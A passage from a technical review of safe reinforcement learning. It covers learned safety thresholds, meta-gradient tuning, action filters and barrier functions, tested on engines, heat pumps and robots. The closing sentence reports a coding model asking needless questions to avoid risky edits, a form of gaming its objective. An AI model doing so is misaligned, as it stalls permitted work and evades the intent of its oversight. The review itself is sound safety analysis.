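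This is a strong argument against hand-tuning on the live system. If an operator would otherwise test three thresholds with four starting multipliers each, learning the threshold cuts the number of runs from 12 to 4. It is also hard to choose between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 by thinking about acceptable risk, because the threshold applies to a discounted estimate rather than an accident rate.

But a hard-to-interpret threshold is a reason to add a clearer limit rather than leave the acceptable level of danger to the algorithm. For example, the operator could limit actual violations per thousand episodes and let the algorithm adjust its internal threshold to stay within that limit. Meta SAC-Lag has no such outer limit, so if its threshold rises, the learner may be recorded as meeting its constraint even though it became more dangerous.

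Other methods change the threshold but leave people in control of it. Tomashevskiy starts from a fixed value and tightens it when the traffic is predicted to change faster than the car can adapt, so a threshold of 0.2 might drop to 0.15 but would never rise to 0.25. *Safety Modulation* starts with a looser budget and brings it back to the required value on a fixed schedule. If the required budget is 25 and the schedule starts at twice that, the learner may incur a cost of 50 at first. This is worse for a live system than a rule that only tightens, but the operator knows in advance how much extra cost the schedule allows and for how long.

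An algorithm can also reasonably learn a threshold that is a fact about the world. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) estimates unknown safety thresholds from samples collected during learning and gives theoretical guarantees for the estimates. For example, a robot might need to learn how much weight a shelf can hold. The shelf's strength doesn't depend on how much reward the robot earns by overloading it, whereas Meta SAC-Lag's threshold depends directly on estimated reward.

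Setting the threshold too low or too high can cause problems. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) found that very low thresholds stopped its learner from exploring enough to improve, while raising them caused an exponential increase in violations. Its method adapts the threshold during learning, as does the one in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which responds to traffic density and sudden changes in traffic. The second paper warns that poorly specified thresholds could lead to misuse of its method, and that real vehicles would need separate validation.

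A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no successor that learns the safety threshold itself by meta-gradient. The closest is *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), which covers systems of AI agents that delegate tasks to each other. It learns how much weight to give safety in each situation, but keeps a separate constraint. This is better because the algorithm can become more cautious before it reaches the limit, but can't change the limit. Meta-gradients are still used for ordinary settings. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, tunes a coefficient in the policy update, but it learns from fixed recordings, so a bad value can't cause an accident during training. Some newer methods make part of the tuning unnecessary. Yu and colleagues, for example, solve for the multiplier directly, which removes the learning rate that MetaL adjusts.

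### Effects beyond the next update

Meta SAC-Lag and MetaL both calculate how a setting affects the next update, but a bad learning rate or threshold may not cause harm until thousands of updates later. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) tested for this problem in ordinary neural-network training. Methods that tuned the learning rate for its short-term effect did far worse than a fixed rate chosen by hand, and sometimes learning nearly stopped. This happened even when the methods measured the effect over 100 or 1,000 steps.

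As in population-based training, lowering the learning rate often helps at once, so a short-sighted tuner keeps lowering it.

*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) differentiates through several updates instead of one, to measure more of a setting's long-term effect. But *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) found that using more updates makes the estimate noisier, though less biased. A noisy estimate could move a safety setting the wrong way by chance.

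*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) calculates how settings affect a complete, large-scale training run. This avoids the short horizon, but the improved settings only help the next run, and a learner on a live system has only one run.

The second batch may not provide much new information either. In the original method, the learner tests an updated policy on experience collected after the update. Honari instead uses another sample of stored experience, which avoids extra actions on the robot. However, the test then relies on the learner's own estimates of reward and risk at states it has already visited, so, like other tests on recorded data, it can miss dangers that aren't in the records.

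### Checking a step before accepting it

Neither MetaL nor Meta SAC-Lag guarantees safety during learning. Honari's thesis adds a check to a different algorithm, Adaptive SORL, which uses a weight $w$ to reduce the reward for risky actions. The meta-gradient proposes a new weight, and the algorithm accepts it only if

$$\Delta(w) > 0$$

where $\Delta$ compares the worst return from staying safe forever with the best return from a path that ends in a violation. If the condition holds, safe actions have a higher value than unsafe ones, so a learner that finds the best policy will avoid violations. The proof assumes that violations follow predictably from the state and action, and that once a violation becomes unavoidable it happens within a known number of steps, which Honari set to 10.

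The check is useful because the gradient can't override it, but it protects only the finished policy, and the learner may still cause violations while its value estimates are wrong. In tests on seven simulated tasks, Adaptive SORL was among the better methods on four, but other algorithms beat it on tasks with an ant-like robot, a drone and the egg. Honari suggests that Adaptive SORL needed too much experience to tune the weight on those tasks, and blames the neural-network approximations used in the meta-gradient.

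## Blocking unsafe actions whatever the settings

An action filter protects the system during learning as well as afterwards, whereas Honari's check protects only the finished policy. The filter checks each action the learner proposes before it reaches the machine, and replaces any that it predicts would break a limit. Hyperparameters such as the learning rate and entropy weight affect only what the learner proposes, so if the filter works, a bad value lowers performance but doesn't cause a violation.

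The simplest filter for the example controller is a cap at 1.0. With the worst combination of learning rate and exploration described earlier, 22.7% of its outputs were above the limit, and the cap would change each of them to 1.0. A filter needs more information when the limit applies to something the action causes, such as a temperature.

### Correcting one action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, derived a simple correction for this case. Their filter monitors a safety signal $c$, such as a temperature, that must not exceed a limit $C$. A neural network $g(s)$, trained beforehand, estimates how strongly each part of the action changes the signal in state $s$. The predicted next value is

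$$c' \approx c + g^\top a$$

The filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one, $a_0$:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + g^\top a \le C$$

If $a_0$ already meets the constraint, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the closest permitted action brings the signal exactly to the limit. The shortest route there is along $g$, the direction in which the signal changes fastest, so the answer has the form $a = a_0 - \lambda g$. Substituting this into $c + g^\top a = C$ gives

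$$\lambda = \frac{c + g^\top a_0 - C}{g^\top g}$$

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. This $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, but the filter recalculates it for each action, so the filter doesn't need violations to find the right value.

Suppose the example controller heats a vessel that is at 96 degrees and must not exceed 100, and each unit of output adds 5 degrees by the next step. A proposed output of 0.85 would bring the vessel to 100.25 degrees. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.25/25 = 0.01$, and the filter lowers the output to $0.85 - 0.01 \times 5 = 0.80$. An output of 0.6 would pass unchanged.

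The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. If two do, correcting for one could violate the other, and the filter has to solve a slightly larger optimisation problem.

Dalal and colleagues tested the filter with a DDPG learner on four simulated tasks, in which a ball had to stay inside a box or a spaceship had to avoid walls. In ten runs per task, they counted no violations in the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode. They also tried penalising the learner for coming within a set distance of the walls. All six distances they tested led to many violations, and the best distance varied between tasks without any clear pattern.

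The zero does not include the data used to train the network. For each task, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending at a time limit or a violation. They suggest that on a real system, a conservative backup controller could take over before the true limit is reached. An operator could also train the network on old logs, but a network that predicts those logs accurately may still make a poor filter. When the researchers repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the filter worked less well.

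The experiments used DDPG settings chosen by a search, so they don't directly test the filter with bad settings. The formula should still work with them, since it doesn't depend on how the learner chose $a_0$. But a bad setting could take the system into states where the network's predictions are wrong.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that looks only one step ahead can act too late. A fast car one metre from a wall can't brake in time to avoid hitting it. Dalal and colleagues dealt with momentum by starting to correct actions a short distance from the walls.

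A control barrier function is a more systematic solution. It is a formula $h(s)$ for the safety margin, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter permits an action only if

$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_k), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1$$

The margin can therefore shrink by at most a fixed fraction at each step. After $k$ steps it is at least $\rho^k h(s_0)$, so it never becomes negative if the system starts in a safe state. With $\rho = 0.9$, a vessel 10 degrees below its limit can warm by at most 1 degree in the next step, and after ten steps it is still at least about 3.5 degrees below the limit.

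This works only if every safe state has at least one available action that meets the condition. The distance to the wall that would remain after full braking could therefore be a valid barrier function for the car, but the current distance to the wall is not.

The choice of $\rho$ strongly affects what the learner can do. When the vessel is at 96 degrees, the highest permitted output is 0.8 at $\rho = 0$, 0.4 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.08 at $\rho = 0.9$. Setting $\rho$ to zero gives the one-step rule of Dalal and colleagues.

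### Training a humanoid robot with a filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combined a barrier filter with PPO in *CBF-RL*. Their correction has the same form as the formula above, which makes it fast enough for thousands of simulated robots at once. They derived it for continuous time, so with discrete time steps the margin can fall slightly below zero, by an amount that vanishes as the steps get shorter.

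They also charged the learner for each intervention. If a proposed action misses the barrier condition by $e$ and the filter changes it by a distance $\Delta$, the charge is proportional to

$$e + 1 - e^{-\Delta^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the second part grows. With $e = \Delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the charge is $0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35$ before scaling.

In a navigation task, the researchers trained policies with and without the filter and the penalty, then tested each in 1,000 random environments. Success meant reaching the goal without a collision.

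| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and charge | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Charge only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The first two policies looked equally good with the filter on. But the policy trained with only the filter had never needed to learn to avoid obstacles, so when the filter was off, it did worse than a policy trained with no protection.

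The researchers then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran the policy on the real robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to move towards them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high that a policy trained without the safety terms failed to climb. These results show that safe behaviour can carry over from a simulator, but because all the learning took place in simulation, they don't show whether the filter would protect a humanoid that learns on real hardware.

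### Learning on a real engine

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained DDPG from scratch on a single-cylinder research engine. For every combustion cycle, the learner set the valve timing and the amounts of gasoline and ethanol to inject. The fuel mixture in this engine ignites by itself, which is efficient but hard to control, and one bad action can raise the pressure fast enough to damage the engine.

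The researchers first mapped the safe actions with a separate program. It started from a known safe point, moved outward in several directions, and recorded where the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. During learning, a filter estimated the limit for each action by interpolating between the nearest recorded limits. If an action exceeded that limit, the filter moved it back toward the safe starting point, and the learner received a penalty that grew with how far the action had exceeded the limit.

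In one group of combustion cycles, 88.5% of the learner's early proposals were outside the permitted region. The share fell to 53.2% after 12,500 training cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. Learning levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, which took 1.1 hours of engine running, or about two hours including pauses for computation.

The table compares the trained policy with an existing neural-network controller in a validation run.

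| Measure | Learned policy | Reference controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles over the pressure-rise limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average overshoot, bar per degree of crank rotation | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Error in engine load, bar | 0.137 | 0.107 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

This is strong evidence that a learner can train on dangerous equipment within hours. However, the reference controller could not enforce the pressure limit, so it was easy to beat on safety. The researchers also designed the filter to allow small violations, because engine behaviour varies from cycle to cycle and they had set the recorded limits conservatively.

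The two hours do not include mapping the limits, which took 68,000 cycles, or about 1.5 hours at the same rate. The program found those limits by reaching them. Bedei and colleagues also chose the learning rate, exploration noise and other hyperparameters by repeated manual tuning, which the two hours exclude, and did not report how many runs it took. The filter may well have made this tuning safer, but they did not compare violations at different settings.

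In a second experiment, the learner had to get half of its energy from ethanol. This took it outside the mapped region, so the researchers turned the filter off and cut the standard deviation of the exploration noise from 0.5 to 0.3. Violations in validation fell from 159 at the start to 64 after 60,000 cycles and 4 after 120,000. Cautious exploration worked here, starting from the policy learned with the filter in the first experiment. Validation in that experiment had found only 19 violations, compared with 159 at the start of this one, so a single validation run may be a poor guide to a policy's safety.

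### Tuning an electric car's heat pump

*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) provides the closest real-world example of online tuning within a safety limit. Its learner tuned one setting of an electric car's heat pump, the target for how far the refrigerant cools below its condensation temperature. A higher target improves efficiency up to a point but also raises the pressure, which must stay below a limit. The setting belongs to an ordinary controller, so the example does not test tuning a learning rate. Each trial is also independent of the ones before it, which makes the problem much easier.

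The method starts from a known safe setting and tries one value on either side. A Gaussian process then estimates the efficiency of untested settings and picks a direction that is both uncertain and promising. If that direction leads beyond the settings already tested, toward the pressure limit, a barrier value $B$ determines the size of the step:

$$\text{step} = \frac{\epsilon_B}{B}$$

The barrier value $B$ grows as the pressure approaches its limit, so the steps shrink. With the constant $\epsilon_B = 30$ from the simulations, a barrier value of 60 allows a step of 0.5 degrees. The search stops at a value of 170, which would allow a step of only 0.18 degrees.

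In simulation, the search took 18 trials of about five minutes each, or 1.5 hours, and stayed within the limit. Random search took 2.08 hours, a search guided only by uncertainty took 1.83 hours, and both broke the limit.

In 2026, the same researchers tested the method on a real car in a climate chamber (*Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*). The method tried seven or eight settings in each of three operating conditions, caused no violations, and came within 2% of the best efficiency. At five minutes per trial, each search would have taken 35 to 40 minutes. The existing hand-calibrated controller was also within 2%, so the main benefit was a 69% reduction in calibration time. This figure covers the whole development process, including the simulation work that the new method avoids.

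The tests on the car were a weak test of the barrier. The best setting was 7 to 11 degrees away from the one that would reach the pressure limit, so looking for it was unlikely to take the search near the limit. The first two exploratory steps were also fixed at 3 degrees, regardless of the barrier value. If the starting point had been within 3 degrees of the limit, the search could have exceeded it immediately.

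The search also depended on earlier data, because Garg and colleagues took the Gaussian process's own settings from a separate sweep of the heat pump from 3 to 30 degrees. That sweep extended past 21.2 degrees, which corresponded to the pressure limit in the first condition. An operator who can't risk such a sweep would need another way to choose the settings.

### Blending in a safe action

Most filters do nothing until an action looks dangerous, then intervene abruptly. AutoSafe, from Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, gradually mixes the learner's action with one from a trusted controller:

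$$a = (1-w)\,a_{\text{learner}} + w\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $w$ depends on the safety margin $m$, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

$$w = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

The learner adjusts $p$ along with its policy during training. Halfway to the boundary, $w$ is 0.38 at $p = 1$ but only 0.08 at $p = 5$, so a higher $p$ leaves the learner in control for longer. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, the trusted controller takes over completely, whatever the value of $p$. This is a good way to let an algorithm tune a safety-related setting, because the tuning cannot disable this takeover.

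Blending also reduces exploration near danger. Suppose the example controller has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the trusted controller outputs 0.5. Giving the trusted controller a weight of 0.4 lowers the mean to 0.71 and the standard deviation to 0.06. The chance of exceeding 1.0 falls from 6.7% to less than one in a million.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks. The table gives the average number of violations over five runs.

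| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without protection | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Barrier filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Abrupt switch to the trusted controller | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The abrupt switch was nearly as safe as AutoSafe, but its return on the quadrotor was 17.5, compared with 741 for AutoSafe. AutoSafe also learned on a real cart-pole in three runs, with a small onboard computer choosing actions 50 times a second. The researchers report that it acted safely as its performance improved, and that the weight on the trusted controller fell over time.

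Reducing the weight is dangerous without the final takeover. A rival method, AdaLam, adjusted a similar weight solely to improve performance, and violations rose sharply as the weight fell. Cao and colleagues also considered changing $p$ on a fixed schedule, but concluded that each task would need its own, because the best value varied substantially between tasks and they found no way to calculate it in advance.

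### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter can only block dangers that its model predicts. Suppose wear raises the vessel's heating response from 5 to 6 degrees per unit of output. At 96 degrees, a filter that still uses 5 permits an output of 0.8, and the vessel reaches 100.8 degrees, which exceeds the limit even though the filter applied its rule correctly.

A bad filter can be worse than none. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the four-legged robot had about nine times as many violations with the barrier filter as with unprotected SAC. A valid barrier function with an accurate model should have prevented nearly all of them, so the function or the model was probably wrong for that robot.

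Widening the margin allows for some model error. If the operator lowers the vessel's limit to 99 degrees, the outdated filter permits an output of only 0.6, and the vessel reaches 99.6. The margin needed depends on how fast the system changes and how quickly the software can update its model.

Tomashevskiy's July 2026 proposal treats this speed of adjustment as a safety constraint in its own right, and tightens the simulated car's threshold ahead of fast changes in traffic. This suggests that a learner with a low learning rate needs a wider margin. A tuner could then try slow settings without assuming they are safe. But the method needs some forecast of the change, and results from simulated traffic are weak evidence of how well it would work on a real road.

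Filters have hyperparameters too. The researchers found the engine filter's tolerance of 0.15 by trial and error. The heat pump's step constant can cause a violation if it is too large. Cao and colleagues found that a lower threshold for intervening led to more violations. As with the cost budget, the tuner must not be able to change these values.

### How a filter hides a bad setting

When a filter blocks unsafe actions, a tuner that counts violations may be unable to tell safe settings from dangerous ones. With a cap at 1.0, the example controller causes no violations whether it proposes an excessive output once in 31,600 actions or in nearly a quarter of them. If higher outputs earn more reward, the tuner may even choose the more dangerous setting, since it earns the reward for an output of 1.0 while the cap prevents the harm. The danger appears only if the filter fails or someone removes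 it, as in the navigation test where success fell from 98.8% to 38.7%.

The cap also gives the learner a misleading signal. Proposed outputs of 1.1 and 1.5 both become 1.0 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't learn from the reward that 1.5 is worse. If its mean output drifts to 1.5, the cap changes nearly every action to 1.0. Changing the entropy weight then has almost no visible effect, and a tuner could wrongly conclude that the setting doesn't matter.

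Cao and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a simulated cart-pole by giving the learner a different goal from the trusted controller. The trusted controller steered the cart to the centre, while the learner had to hold it up to 20 centimetres away. With abrupt switching, the number of interventions fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. The learner's value estimates became unstable and its progress stalled. A tuner might attribute this to the learning rate when the cause was the conflict with the filter.

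Not every filter has this effect. In Dalal and colleagues' videos of one spaceship task, the corrections became less frequent as the learner picked up the manoeuvres itself, even though interventions carried no penalty.

### Charging for interventions

A partial remedy is to penalize each intervention, even though the filter prevented the violation. The tuner can then compare settings by how often they need correction. The penalty should depend on the action the learner proposed, because the corrected action always looks safe.

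Suppose a reckless setting earns 0.02 more reward per step than a cautious one, but the filter corrects 22.7% of its actions and almost none of the cautious setting's. A penalty of 0.1 per intervention lowers the reckless setting's reward by about 0.023 per step, so the cautious setting scores higher. A penalty of 0.05 lowers it by about 0.011, and the reckless setting scores higher. The size of the penalty is therefore another hyperparameter. An operator could avoid choosing it by setting a separate limit on interventions, such as one per 1,000 actions, and rejecting any setting that exceeds it.

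Yang and colleagues' results support penalizing the learner, as well as the tuner, for proposing unsafe actions. Adding this penalty to training with the filter raised the learner's success rate from 38.7% to 92.7% when it later acted without the filter. On the engine, unsafe proposals became much rarer under a similar penalty, but Bedei and colleagues did not test the filter without the penalty.

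The penalty for interventions can also make a learner too cautious, since staying far from every limit avoids all interventions, and it applies only to dangers that the filter detects. When the worn vessel reaches 100.8 degrees, the filter doesn't intervene, so the tuner records no penalty.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

A filter cannot enforce a limit that its designers left out. Berkenkamp and colleagues, for example, added a rotation limit only after their drone crashed. The heat-pump method handled only the pressure limit, while the car's existing safety software handled compressor temperature and the state of the refrigerant. Without that software, the learner could have stayed within the pressure limit and still damaged the compressor.

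Some harms are hard to write as constraints. Cursor's coding model asked questions to avoid risky edits, and a filter could not have blocked this behavior because no single question was unsafe.
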